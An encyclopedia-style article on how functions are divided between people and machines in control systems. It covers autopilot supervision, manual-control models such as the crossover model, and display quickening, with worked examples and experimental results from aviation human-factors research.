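# Human roles in automated control systems and the allocation of functions between people and machines

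## Where a person can stand in a control system

An automated control system is a set of sensors, computers and moving parts that keeps a process close to a goal with little help from a person. Autopilots, refineries and power stations all contain them. Hardly any run entirely alone, because people have to choose the goal, monitor the result and cope when the equipment fails. Function allocation means deciding which parts of that work go to people, which to machines and which to both. Engineers and psychologists have argued over it since the 1940s, mostly within a discipline known as human factors, ergonomics or engineering psychology. Roscoe, who joined the discipline in its first decade, describes dividing functions between people and machines as its first concern in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997).

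### One loop, flown three ways

In a control loop, or feedback loop, a sensor (or an eye) measures the state of the system, a person or a device compares the measurement with the goal, and an action changes the state to bring it closer to the goal. Then the cycle repeats, and the next measurement shows how well the last action worked.

Take an aircraft that should be flying at 5,000 feet. A gust lifts it to 5,060. The error is the goal minus the measurement:

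error = 5,000 − 5,060 = −60 feet

The minus sign means the aircraft is too high and needs to descend, and the size of the error roughly indicates how much correction to make. The nose drops slightly, the aircraft sinks, and the error shrinks. The nose then has to come up again before the aircraft drops below 5,000 feet. These corrections continue throughout because the air keeps moving.

In the oldest arrangement, called manual control, the pilot does all of this by hand, reading the altimeter and easing the control column forward or back. The operator closes the loop by making continuous or frequent corrections. Even a pilot flying by hand depends on instruments, because people cannot keep an aircraft steady by bodily sensation alone, as Billings (1991) points out in the NASA study *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. In newer airliners, one or more computers also sit between the pilot's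 stick and the control surfaces, but the control is still manual because the pilot does the comparing and correcting.

An autopilot takes over that part. The earliest ones only kept the wings level. Later ones steadied the aircraft in all three axes, and some then gained a pressure sensor, so the pilot could fly to the right height, set the autopilot to hold it, and let go. The altitude mode of a modern light aircraft works in much the same way. It holds the barometric pressure at which the aircraft was flying when the pilot engaged the mode, according to the chapter *Automated Flight Control* in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009). The autopilot computes the movement it needs, and electric actuators called servos move the control surfaces.

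Under the FAA's procedure, the pilot still has to specify the height, engage the mode, check on the panel that it has engaged, check that the aircraft is doing what it should, and stay ready to fly by hand. The FAA also warns pilots not to "help" the autopilot. If a pilot pushes on the column while altitude hold is on, the autopilot trims the aircraft against the push, and the FAA blames this kind of assistance for more than a few crashes.

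Another problem with light-aircraft autopilots is that most can point the nose up or down but cannot move the throttle. Suppose the pilot levels off after a descent and forgets to add power. The autopilot raises the nose to hold height, the aircraft slows, the nose goes higher still, and eventually the wing stalls. The task of holding height is split between the pilot and the autopilot, and the autopilot does its part as designed right up to the stall.

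A flight-management computer moves the pilot another step back from direct control. The pilot enters the route and altitudes, often before take-off, and the computer passes them to the autopilot one after another. The FAA describes this as a "managerial role". On the airliners Billings studied, the computer could conduct an entire flight without new goals from the pilots, but they often had to give it new ones during the descent, when air traffic control changed the cleared path.

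Flying with the autopilot and flying with the computer are both supervisory control, in which a machine closes the loop and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. The autopilot's goal is a single value to hold now, while the computer's goals cover the whole flight.

Billings represents aircraft control as nested loops. The inner loop controls the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank), an intermediate loop maintains a path, such as a height or heading, and an outer loop manages the trip. Pilots make corrections less often the further out they work. But each added loop has its own displays and behavior, which the pilot must also keep track of. Billings cites observations that automation reduces workload in cruise, when it is already low, and may increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is already high. He leaves open whether the cause is automation itself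 or only clumsy ways of operating it.

### Functions, tasks and who answers for them

A function is work the system must get done, such as holding height, described without specifying who or what does it. A task is a smaller step in carrying out a function, such as reading the altimeter or moving the throttle. Billings starts from the mission, which for an airliner is moving passengers and cargo between two points, and identifies five kinds of function in it: controlling attitude, controlling the flight path, managing position, managing the aircraft's systems, and communicating with the people who direct its movements. Each breaks down into tasks, many of which either a person or a machine could do.

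A designer deciding whether to give a task to a person or a machine has to start with a description that leaves the choice open, such as "Establish the present height." "Read the altimeter" already implies that a person will do it.

An operator is anyone who works in a control system or supervises it. A pilot flying by hand through turbulence is an operator, and so is a pilot who has touched only a keypad for the past three hours.

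Authority is the power to decide or act, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. In aviation the two are supposed to go together. American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority, which Billings interprets as a way to let the pilot meet an equally broad responsibility. Automation does not reduce that responsibility. The FAA (2022) treats autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload but do not relieve the crew of any responsibility for the flight path.

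However, automation can reduce a person's authority. Some propeller aircraft after the Second World War carried a device that detected a loss of thrust during take-off and turned the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. Pilots armed the device beforehand, and it then acted without warning. It helped when it worked, but Billings records several accidents in which such devices had shut down healthy engines, leaving pilots responsible for flights endangered by an action they had no say in.

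Billings thought this kind of split indefensible. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker recalls him arguing that nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Billings was talking about air traffic control, where people would in the end hold the human controller responsible. His principle is hard to fault on fairness, but it is demanding as a design rule, since almost any automatic device worth having will sometimes act before a person can.

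### Six roles

A person can take at least six positions around a control loop. The *controller* closes the loop by hand. The *planner* decides the goals in advance and enters them. In flying, planning continues after take-off. The FAA calls route changes inevitable when flying on instruments, and one of the better reasons to have an autopilot is that it holds altitude while the pilot is looking down to reprogram the route.

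The *monitor* watches for a gap between what the machine is doing and what it should be doing. This requires knowing both, and it can be surprisingly hard to tell what the machine is doing. For example, when a climbing aircraft nears its assigned height, many autopilots automatically switch from a mode that holds a rate of climb to one that holds height. If the pilot changes a setting during those few moments, the autopilot usually cancels the switch and the aircraft keeps climbing, even though nothing has malfunctioned. A pilot who has not noticed which mode is active will end up at the wrong height.

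According to Roscoe, people are also poor at keeping watch. Designers have responded partly by having machines monitor people. Billings argued that pilots and computers should monitor each other because both fail unpredictably.

The *emergency back-up* takes over when the machine cannot carry on. The monitor usually does this job too, but it requires practised manual skill as well as the attention needed for monitoring. A pilot who notices the altitude drifting may have to correct it by hand, and a good autopilot leaves few occasions to practise. The FAA therefore urges pilots to switch the autopilot off regularly and fly by hand.

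A *reviewer of decisions* approves or rejects actions that the machine proposes. Billings found an early example in the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot acted to allow it. He liked this arrangement because it kept pilots aware of what the aircraft was about to do, but he worried that consent could become perfunctory and admitted that nobody yet knew how to prevent this. Officials have the same role when they sign off on rulings that a computer has drafted.

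The *maintainer* keeps the equipment fit to use by testing, repairing and updating it. Most of this work happens on the ground and out of sight, but pilots do a little of it when they run the autopilot's checks before departure.

Real jobs combine these roles. Billings describes a pilot who sets engine thrust by hand, manages the autopilot, and uses a separate guidance display to monitor the navigation. The pilot acts as controller, planner and monitor within a few seconds.

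### From gun-laying to AI agents

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the study of people and machines into three fifteen-year phases, starting in 1940. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) reprints the essay from the late 1980s in which he did so. He concedes that such dates are always precarious, but they are a usable way to organize the history.

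The first phase dealt with problems raised by the war. Armies were producing aircraft, tanks and guns in record numbers, and the people operating them kept making mistakes. A psychology unit at Cambridge that included Kenneth Craik began working on the design of aircraft and armoured equipment in 1939. Researchers at Tufts College near Boston began studying anti-aircraft artillery in 1942, and in 1944 the British engineer Arnold Tustin described a gunner with the equations that engineers used for machines. Roscoe, who relies largely on memory and old correspondence, tells the best-known story of the period. In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots of certain American aircraft kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The fault was in the cockpit, where the two controls sat side by side and looked nearly identical, though the accident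 reports had called it pilot error. On the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis had a small rubber-tyred wheel fixed to one control and a wedge to the other, and the accidents stopped.

Paul Fitts, who ran the psychology branch that the Army Air Forces set up at Wright Field in Ohio in 1945, developed this thinking further. In a report on equipment design, he based the section on controls on the idea of man as "a link in a control system". He then edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), which covered air traffic as a whole. The Fitts list comes from this report and consists of eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. In Sheridan's second phase, from 1955 to 1970, researchers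 applied mathematics from control and communication engineering to the human operator.

Computers entered the loop gradually. The jet airliners of the 1950s carried central air data computers that measured air pressure precisely, so in the height-holding loop computers took over measuring some time before planning. Digital computers later made flight management possible. Crews also shrank. Better radios had already replaced the radio operator, automatic navigation replaced the navigator, and automation of the aircraft's internal systems helped make it practical to fly large airliners with two people instead of three. Computers changed the field most in Sheridan's third phase, from 1970 to 1985. Engineers were by then applying the idea of supervision well outside aviation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), for example, applied it to remotely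 operated underwater vehicles.

The newest machine to supervise is the AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It still follows a recognisable control loop, in which the agent's software takes in the result of each action and uses it to select the next one in pursuit of a goal. However, the goal is often a paragraph of instructions rather than a number like 5,000 feet, so it is much less clear how to measure the error. Sheridan anticipated a version of this difficulty. He argued that once machines do the sensing and acting, people supply the goals and the standards of what is good, but it is difficult or impossible to get them to state these exactly. He noted that AI researchers were already encroaching on planning, and supposed that deciding what is valuable might be the last role left to people.

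This history produced no agreed way to divide work between people and machines. When Billings wrote in 1991, the American airlines' trade association was complaining that automation had no scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the machine. The choice has practical effects even for a device as small as the altitude alerter, which chimes as an aircraft nears or leaves its assigned altitude. Alerters became compulsory on commercial jets in the early 1970s, after a growing number of altitude deviations. Deviations fell overall, but the FAA notes that incident reports also revealed a new kind of error. Some pilots had stopped watching their altitude and were listening for the chime instead, so if they missed it, nothing else prevented a deviation. The designers had meant the alerter as a back-up, but handing over this minor function changed how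 pilots did the rest of the job. It remained unclear how to decide which functions should go to a person, and how that decision affects the person's ability to supervise the rest.

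## Measuring the person as a controller

To compare a pilot with an autopilot, an engineer needs a description that fits both. Engineers already had one for the autopilot. A motor or an amplifier has an input, an output and a formula linking the two, so a designer can calculate whether a loop built from such parts will settle or oscillate. Nobody had a formula for the pilot, and in 1930 W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, doubted that anyone would find one. They thought the mathematics "almost impossible on account of the adaptability of the pilot", because a pilot who had learned the best way to handle one aircraft would change methods, perhaps without noticing, in the next.

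McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote that warning near the start of a review they wrote for NATO. They had been measuring pilots for most of the previous twenty years. Crowley and Skan were right that pilots adapt, but pilots do so in a very regular way, and one short equation describes a surprising amount of that adaptation.

### Tustin's gunners

Tustin made the first good measurements in his wartime work at Metropolitan-Vickers, where he tested men steering a power-driven gun. The gunner held a spring-loaded grip and tried to keep a simulated tank turret on its target. Roughly, the grip's position set how fast the turret turned. Tustin wanted to find the law relating the error the gunner saw to the movement of his hand.

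He hoped the law would be close to linear. In a linear system, twice the error produces twice the movement, and the response to two errors at once is the sum of the responses to each. Gunners don't behave exactly this way, but engineers had a well-developed theory of linear servomechanisms, which are powered devices that follow a command by correcting their own error. If a gunner was even roughly linear, engineers could include him in the same equations as the motor.

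Tustin dealt with the untidiness by splitting the response in two. The *describing function* is the linear part, the portion of the hand's movement that a suitable linear device would have produced from the same error. The *remnant* is whatever is left over. In the simplest case:

hand movement = gain × (error a moment ago) + remnant

where the gain is the amount of movement per unit of error. Two American groups, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Aberdeen Proving Ground, made much the same assumption about gunners during the war without knowing of Tustin's work.

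To separate the two parts, later experimenters often moved the target by adding together several sine waves (ten, in one widely used version) at frequencies they had chosen beforehand. The sum is too irregular for the operator to learn. Any hand movement at those frequencies that keeps a fixed relation to the target belongs to the describing function. Movement at other frequencies counts as remnant, because it was not in the target and the operator must have added it. In 1957, McRuer and Krendel's *Dynamic Response of Human Operators* gathered all the available material, published or not, into this two-part form.

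A describing function holds only for the situation in which someone measured it. If the target's motion or the machine changes, the same person needs a new one. This is Crowley and Skan's objection again, but it is much less serious if the function changes according to a rule.

Tustin also argued that a gunner's delay in responding puts an upper limit on accuracy, however good the gunner or the gun. The gunner's hand always moves a little after his eye has seen the error, and the target keeps moving during that time.

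### Craik's intermittent corrections

Craik, at Cambridge, described the same kind of operator very differently. His two papers on the human operator in control systems, published in 1947 and 1948 after his death in an accident in 1945, treated the operator as an intermittent corrector. The operator notices an error and starts a predetermined movement, which he can do little to change once it is under way. When it ends, he looks again and starts another, with about half a second between corrections.

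Margaret Vince, also at Cambridge, tested this with targets that jumped. People responded to a single jump with an ordinary reaction time. If a second jump followed within about half a second, they responded to it late, as though still busy with the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, by analogy with a nerve that cannot fire again immediately. A gunner tracking a target that swerves twice in quick succession therefore responds promptly only to the first swerve. W. E. Hick reported further evidence of discontinuous tracking in 1948.

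If operators corrected in steps at a fixed rhythm, rather than smoothly, the frequencies of their movements should show sharp peaks. Researchers looked carefully and found none. However, a study from a 1967 conference on manual control (NASA, 1967) showed that random variation in the interval between corrections would blur the peaks, so people might still correct in steps, just not at a constant rate.

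McRuer and Krendel traced most of the remnant in simple tasks to random moment-to-moment changes in the operator's gain and delay. This is evidence against a version of Craik's theory in which corrections come at fixed intervals. It is much weaker evidence against Vince's result, which concerns two sudden events close together, because averages over a long run of tracking are badly suited to reveal how the operator responds to such events. The continuous description is usually good enough for a slowly wandering target.

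### Three kinds of control

Measurements of a person as a controller depend on the machine as much as on the person. In *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, Bekey (1969) sorts hand controls by how the output responds when the operator moves the handle and holds it there. With a position control, the output moves to a new position and stays. With a rate control, it moves at a steady speed, as when a rheostat sets the speed of an electric motor. With an acceleration control, it keeps speeding up.

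McRuer and Krendel studied how a person controls a simulated vehicle. Their main subject was a professional instructor pilot who had practised the task extensively. He watched a cathode-ray screen that showed only the error, and he moved a small, stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. An analogue computer simulated the vehicle. He had to keep the error at zero while an irregular signal kept disturbing it. The analysis was very simple. They took the recorded traces of the error and the stick, and slid one along the other until they matched.

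With the rate control, the pilot behaved like an amplifier with a delay. The stick trace looked like a scaled copy of the error trace, 0.14 seconds late, apart from a few small wiggles that were the remnant.

With the position control, the stick's movements did not obviously resemble the error until McRuer and Krendel added up the error over time. The stick followed this running total 0.18 seconds late. With the acceleration control, the pilot's stick followed the speed at which the error was changing, 0.43 seconds late. The two delays are not strictly comparable because the position-control records came from a different and fairly untrained person.

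Engineers write 1/s for adding a signal up over time, s for taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) for delaying it by τ seconds. Yc stands for the machine, Yp for the linear part of the person, and Kc and Kp for their gains.

| Control | Machine, Yc | Person, Yp | What the person responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kc | Kp·e^(−τs)/s | The error added up over time |
| Rate | Kc/s | Kp·e^(−τs) | The error itself |
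| Acceleration | Kc/s² | Kp·s·e^(−τs) | How fast the error is changing |

An acceleration control is hard to use because the operator has to react to where the system is going, which takes longer than reacting to where it is. When a spacecraft's automatic damping is off, for example, moving the stick starts the craft turning, and it keeps turning after the stick returns to centre. To stop it on the mark, the pilot has to push the stick the other way before the craft gets there, while the display still shows an error in the original direction. The pilot's stick movements also tend to come in pulses.

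Some machines would require the operator to respond to the acceleration of the error as well. McRuer and Krendel report that people can do this only with extreme difficulty and not for long, and they doubt that it is ever useful in flying.

### The crossover model

Multiply the machine by the person in each row of the table. The first gives Kc·Kp·e^(−τs)/s. So does the second. In the third, the person's s cancels one of the machine's two, and the answer is the same again. The machines differ and the person's behaviour differs, but the combination keeps one form. Writing ωc for the combined gain, and replacing s with jω so that the formula applies to sine waves, gives

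Yp·Yc ≈ ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

This is the crossover model, which Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed during the 1960s. ω is the frequency of a sine wave in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.28 radians per second), and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. The model directly addresses Crowley and Skan's point. The pilot does change methods to suit the aircraft, but in whatever way keeps this product the same.

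Why this form? A sine wave passing through person and machine comes out with a new size and a delay. The formula gives both:

size = ωc/ω

lag = 90° + ωτ (with ωτ converted to degrees)

Slow errors have a small ω, so they get a large correction, as they should from a good controller. Very fast errors get hardly any. The correction is exactly as large as the error at an intermediate frequency, ωc, which is why ωc is called the crossover frequency.

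Lag matters most at the crossover frequency. A correction is meant to oppose the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, the error has reversed and the correction adds to it. The total lag at this frequency therefore has to stay below 180 degrees. A single integration over time adds 90 degrees of lag, which leaves less than 90 for the operator's delay.

An acceleration control integrates its input twice, since force builds speed and speed builds distance, so the machine alone reaches the 180-degree limit on phase lag. An operator who pushed only in proportion to the error would lose control with any delay, however gently he pushed. He gets 90 degrees back by also responding to how fast the error is changing, as the instructor pilot did.

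In support of the model, McRuer and Krendel tabulate nearly twenty sets of measurements from simulators and real aircraft, and find remarkable agreement among those of the preceding decade. The model fits best near the crossover frequency and poorly far from it. Pilots have consistent personal habits in handling slow errors, which hardly affect stability, but they behave much more alike near the crossover frequency, where mistakes are serious. A good fit near that frequency is enough for many design purposes, because behaviour there largely determines whether the loop is stable.

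### A worked example

Suppose the operator's delay τ is 0.2 seconds and the crossover frequency ωc is 4 radians per second. The extra lag from the delay is

ωc·τ = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians ≈ 46°

and the phase margin, the amount of lag still to spare before the correction starts to feed the error, is

180° − 90° − 46° = 44°

That is a reasonable margin. Now suppose the operator tries harder and makes bigger corrections for the same error, which raises ωc. The margin reaches zero when the delay uses up the remaining 90 degrees, or π/2 radians:

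ωc = (π/2)/τ = 1.571/0.2 ≈ 7.9 radians per second

If an operator makes his corrections just under twice as strong as before, the system oscillates without settling, and still stronger corrections make the oscillation grow.

In the crossover model, the error closes at a speed of ωc times its value τ seconds earlier. If the target jumps 10 millimetres, with ωc = 4 and τ = 0.2 seconds, the error stays at 10 millimetres for the first 0.2 seconds. (Real operators treat sudden jumps differently from a wandering target, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.) The error then closes at 4 × 10 = 40 millimetres per second and falls to 2 millimetres over the next 0.2 seconds. Because the operator is still responding to what he saw 0.2 seconds earlier, he overshoots the target by about 3 millimetres before coming back. At ωc = 8, he has already overshot by 6 millimetres after the same 0.4 seconds,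 and the later swings slowly get bigger.

In pilot-induced oscillation, each of the pilot's corrections comes too late and adds to the next swing. Bekey notes that the pilot can sometimes end the oscillation by ceasing to control the aircraft and letting its own damping settle it.

The example's values are realistic. McRuer and Krendel give measured averages of 4.75 radians per second and 0.18 seconds for a rate control, which leaves a margin of about 41 degrees by the same calculation. For an acceleration control, the averages are 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, and the margin was only about 29 degrees even though the operators had lowered their gain. Acceleration controls are hard because the person responds more slowly, follows less closely and is nearer to losing control.

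The model also predicts how large the errors will be. If the target's motion contains frequencies up to ωi, and ωi is well below ωc, then roughly

(mean squared error) ÷ (mean squared target motion) ≈ (1/3)·(ωi/ωc)²

With ωc at 4 and ωi at 1, the right-hand side is 1/48, and its square root makes the typical error about 14 per cent of the target's typical movement. Doubling ωi to 2 doubles the error to about 29 per cent. The rule fails once the target's frequencies come close to the crossover frequency. Past that point, stronger corrections increase the error, so people sensibly lower their gain.

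The operator's delay grows when the task requires anticipation. It shrinks when the target moves faster, mainly because the operator's arm muscles tense up. To measure it, researchers gave people an unstable machine to control and gradually made it more unstable until they lost control. They inferred the delay from the level of instability at that point. Laboratories soon used this "critical task" to study how alcohol, heat, noise, fatigue and enforced bed rest affect people's control.

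### The operator as an optimiser

The crossover model describes what people do. In 1970 David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison instead asked what the best possible controller would do if it had a person's limitations. Their optimal control model gives the operator a delay, a lag in the muscles, and random noise in both seeing and moving. The noise in seeing grows with the size of the signal the operator is watching.

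Within those limits the modelled operator does as well as the mathematics allows. He works from noisy, out-of-date readings, so he first estimates what the machine's state was a fraction of a second ago. He then uses his knowledge of the machine to predict its state now, and chooses the movement that keeps a cost as low as possible. In a simple version the cost is

cost = mean squared error + g × (mean squared speed of the control movement)

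The second term stands for the effort or discomfort of moving the stick abruptly, and g sets its weight relative to the error.

Anticipation then follows from the calculation and does not have to be added. When the control sets acceleration, the model responds to how fast the error is changing, because that is the best policy. The crossover model quickly becomes awkward with several displays and controls at once, but this model handles them easily. Engineers soon applied it to hovering aircraft and to landings on aircraft carriers.

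This model requires the analyst to set more quantities. If a prediction is wrong, the analyst can usually adjust one of them, and a good fit after adjustment is weaker evidence than a good prediction made beforehand. The standard version also assumes that the operator knows accurately how the machine behaves. That is reasonable for a trained pilot in a familiar aircraft, but much less so for one whose aircraft has just developed a fault.

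### Where the equations stop

For most practical questions about a pilot steering a vehicle, McRuer and Krendel saw no critical research left to do on the basic model, and they concluded that "it should work and it does". They also acknowledged that its scope was narrow. The best measurements came from highly motivated, well-trained men giving one task their full attention in comfortable conditions.

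The model does not explain where goals come from. The operator keeps the error small because the experimenter says to. McRuer and Krendel list instructions and motivation among the things that alter a pilot's behaviour, and note that instructions help set the standard of performance a subject adopts. But the equation cannot represent a pilot deciding that the altitude or the airport is wrong. In the optimal control model, the analyst specifies the goal in the cost function.

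These models also lack planning. At the 1967 conference, the organisers judged that describing functions were adequate for simple, nearly continuous control tasks, but that much more remained to be learned about operators facing hierarchies of decisions. One speaker, Charles Kelley, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that the operator runs a fast internal model of the machine, uses it to predict where present actions will lead, and revises it when the predictions are wrong. The optimal control model later included a little of this, but its prediction only compensates for the operator's own delay, whereas a pilot thinking about the weather at the destination is looking hours ahead. Neither model explains when someone who is only monitoring will glance at a dial, and engineers built separate models for that question.

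Rare events are perhaps the most awkward omission, because the emergency back-up exists to handle them. The describing function is an average that is meaningful only over at least five to ten seconds of steady behaviour, and it requires a machine whose characteristics do not change. McRuer and Krendel observe that the machine meets this requirement in the overwhelming majority of *non-emergency* conditions. For the moments after a sudden change in the machine, they had only models built case by case, and they did not fully understand how pilots decide to switch from one way of controlling to another.

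Researchers saw a connection between ordinary control and emergencies. A pilot can compensate for an awkward aircraft by anticipating more and concentrating harder, but the effort leaves less capacity for dealing with the unexpected. Because the recorded errors may stay small despite this strain, researchers also asked pilots to rate how hard the aircraft was to fly. A designer could spare the pilot that effort by changing the machine.

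## Designing machines that leave the operator a simpler task

Birmingham and Taylor (1954), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* that a control system performs at its best only if engineers design the mechanical parts so that "the human need act only as a simple amplifier". Such an operator only has to move the control in proportion to the error, without keeping a running total of past errors or judging how fast the present one is changing.

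The rule rested on evidence that people respond more precisely and more consistently as their task gets simpler. Birmingham and Taylor claimed this only "for short periods of activity".

McRuer and Krendel's instructor pilot came close to this ideal with a rate control. A position control also requires the operator to integrate, or add up the error over time, and an acceleration control requires him to anticipate the effects of his responses. Birmingham and Taylor had a remedy for each. *Unburdening* relieves him of the integration, and *quickening* shows him the effects immediately, so he has less need to anticipate them. The crossover model later supported the same advice, because when the machine integrates exactly once, the person has to supply only a gain.

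### Unburdening and aided tracking

A gunner may have to follow an aircraft that crosses his view at a steady 2 degrees per second. If the handwheel sets the gun's position, he has to keep turning it for as long as the aircraft is in sight. He is integrating by hand, converting a constant speed into a growing angle. An engineer can give that job to a motor whose speed depends on the handwheel's position. The gunner then sets the wheel once, and the motor keeps the gun turning.

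A pure rate control is awkward at the start. By the time the gunner has matched the aircraft's speed, the gun is pointing some way behind it. To catch up, he has to turn the gun faster than the aircraft is moving, then slow it down at the right moment.

*Aided tracking* combines the two kinds of control. One movement of the handwheel shifts the gun's position and also changes its speed:

change in speed = (change in position) ÷ T

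where T is a time that the designer chooses. Suppose T is 0.5 seconds, the gun is stationary, and the gunner reacts half a second after the aircraft passes through his sight. The gun is then 2 × 0.5 = 1 degree behind. He turns the wheel far enough to move the gun 1 degree, and the same movement adds 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 degrees per second to its speed. The gun is now on the aircraft and keeping pace with it.

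This works because an error in position usually comes from an error in speed. If the gun is too slow by r, it falls rT behind in T seconds, and a wheel movement that removes rT also adds r to the gun's speed. The correction is exact only if the gunner makes it after T seconds. If the gun is 2 degrees per second too slow and he waits a full second, he is 2 degrees behind, and his correction adds 4 degrees per second, twice what is needed. Half a second is a sensible choice for T because it is about the interval Craik described between an operator's corrections.

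Engineers have since replaced the gearing with a computer. *Computer aided manual tracking* describes an optical sight in which a computer estimates the target's speed and supplies that part of the motion, while the operator corrects the remaining error. In preliminary results from simulations with a human operator, aided tracking performed better than unaided tracking against fast aircraft at close range.

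### Quickening

Adding an integration to a machine does not help when the machine already has too many. A helicopter pilot who tilts the aircraft to move sideways approximately sets its acceleration. If he waits until the helicopter is over its mark before levelling off, it will overshoot.

A quickened display leaves the vehicle alone and changes what the operator sees. It adds the vehicle's speed and acceleration to its position, each with a weight:

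displayed error = goal − (position + k1 × speed + k2 × acceleration)

For a goal that stays put, this is the same as

displayed error = error + k1 × (rate of change of error) + k2 × (acceleration of error)

Suppose a helicopter is 10 metres short of the point where it should hover and is drifting towards it at a steady 4 metres per second. Let k1 be 2 seconds and k2 be 2 seconds squared. The display shows

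10 − (2 × 4) − (2 × 0) = 2 metres

A second later, the helicopter is 6 metres short:

6 − (2 × 4) − (2 × 0) = −2 metres

The marker has crossed the centre of the display with six metres still to go, which is the pilot's cue to brake. He tilts the helicopter back until it is losing 1 metre per second of speed every second:

6 − (2 × 4) − (2 × −1) = 0

The marker returns to the centre as soon as the helicopter begins to slow. On an ordinary display, the pilot would have to watch for a while to learn whether he had braked hard enough. With this one, he never has to estimate a speed. If he keeps the marker centred from then on, the helicopter crosses its target position about two and a half seconds later, overshoots by about 0.6 metres and settles back.

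The Naval Research Laboratory tried the idea on several problems. Birmingham, Kahn and Taylor (1954), in *Demonstration of effects of quickening in multiple-coordinate control tasks*, applied it to tasks in which the operator controls more than one direction at once. Sweeney, Bailey and Dowd (1957), in *Comparative evaluation of 3 approaches to helicopter instrumentation for hovering flight*, compared three approaches to designing a helicopter's instruments for hovering.

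Researchers commonly set k1 to 0.5 and k2 to 0.125, values they derived from the theory that people correct intermittently. With these values, the marker also shows roughly where the vehicle will be in half a second. In T seconds, a vehicle with constant acceleration moves by T times its initial speed plus T²/2 times its acceleration, and when T is 0.5, those multipliers are 0.5 and 0.125. The helicopter's weights follow the same rule with T equal to 2 seconds.

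### A centred dot and a late vehicle

Virtually all the early research on quickening measured the error shown on the display, although a vehicle's owner cares about the error in the vehicle's actual position. Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues criticized this practice in *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions* (1965) and measured both errors.

Their operators were ten male employees of the aircraft manufacturer North American Aviation, none of whom had flown or done a tracking task before. Each used an aircraft-type stick to keep a dot at the centre of an oscilloscope. The stick controlled acceleration in two directions at once, and an irregular signal kept moving the goal in each. Every man did 100 one-minute trials with each of four display settings, then ten more with each of three settings in varied order. The scores below, from those last trials, are ratios of mean squared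 error to mean squared goal movement, added over the two directions, so lower is better.

| Display | Error on the screen | Error of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No quickening | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Partial (speed only) | 0.067 | 0.240 |
| Full (speed and acceleration) | 0.062 | 0.350 |

Full quickening cut the error shown on the screen by two-thirds but nearly doubled the real error. Nine of the ten men controlled the vehicle more accurately without it, and one of them had almost six times as much real error with full quickening as with none. The difference in real error between partial quickening and none could have been due to chance. In the earlier trials, all ten men did worse when the display weighted speed more heavily.

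The men had not misunderstood the aim. After every trial they saw their real error on a meter. The trouble comes from the formula for the displayed error, which is zero when

goal − position = k1 × speed + k2 × acceleration

If the goal stands still, the vehicle can come to rest, and then the right-hand side is zero too. If the goal keeps moving, a real error remains. If the helicopter pilot hovers over a ship steaming at 5 metres per second and his display uses speed over the water, he will trail 2 × 5 = 10 metres behind his mark as long as he keeps the marker centred. In Verdi's experiment, the display advanced the vehicle by half a second but did not advance the goal, so a man who centred the dot perfectly would have followed the goal about half a second late. To do better, he would have had to hold the dot off centre by a constantly changing amount, which is harder than the task that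 quickening was supposed to simplify.

Birmingham and Taylor had foreseen this offset and called for an "antibias network", a circuit to deal with it, unless the goal only jumps from one fixed value to another. Verdi and colleagues tested quickening without such a network and concluded that many vehicles would need one. Their result therefore counts more against careless use of quickening than against the 1954 proposal. The plain display may also have had a slight advantage, because the men had practised with it most recently before the final trials.

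The same experiment supports Birmingham and Taylor's view of the operator. Without quickening, the equations that fitted the men's behaviour included a strong response to how fast the error was changing, weighted at about 0.6 seconds in one direction and 0.9 in the other, relative to the error itself. With full quickening, that response almost vanished. The men then acted as amplifiers, with a higher gain than before and a smoothing lag of nearly 0.2 seconds.

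### What the marker hides

A quickened marker shows the vehicle's true position only when the vehicle is at rest. It looks like an ordinary marker and responds to the stick, so a pilot can easily mistake it for one. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, gives the example of a pilot who must manoeuvre suddenly to miss a mountain top. The marker reaches the safe position before the aircraft does, and for a moment the pilot may think he has manoeuvred enough.

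Neal gave eighteen pilots a sluggish acceleration control and had them follow a moving target on a computer screen. They used a marker for the true position, a quickened marker, or both. After two minutes, the pilots did better with the quickened marker or with both than with the true position alone. After ten minutes, they still did best with both, but they now did worst with the quickened marker alone.

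The pilots had most likely learned to anticipate for themselves, so the quickened marker saved them little effort while still hiding the real error. The offset in Verdi's experiment probably contributed too, since the target never stopped moving. Whatever the cause, eight more minutes of tracking reversed the ranking of the two single displays, so Birmingham and Taylor's restriction to short periods seems prudent. It is also unclear whether someone with so simple a task would stay alert for hours.

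Other findings also favour moderate quickening. Neal reviews a 1988 simulation by Garg and Schmidt, in which three pilots controlled eight systems with different amounts of help. Quickening improved tracking to a limited extent, but very heavy quickening made it worse. Tracking improved further when pilots saw the true error alongside a reasonable amount of quickening. Quickening may be most useful to people still learning. Verdi and colleagues cite evidence that practice with a quickened display carries over to an ordinary one, and that people learn faster on a trainer that gradually removes the quickening.

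A more general criticism, which Neal traces to Elkind in 1956, is that these displays draw attention to the innermost loop. The operator thinks about where the stick should be when he should be thinking about where the vehicle is going, and he can keep the marker centred while heading for the wrong destination.

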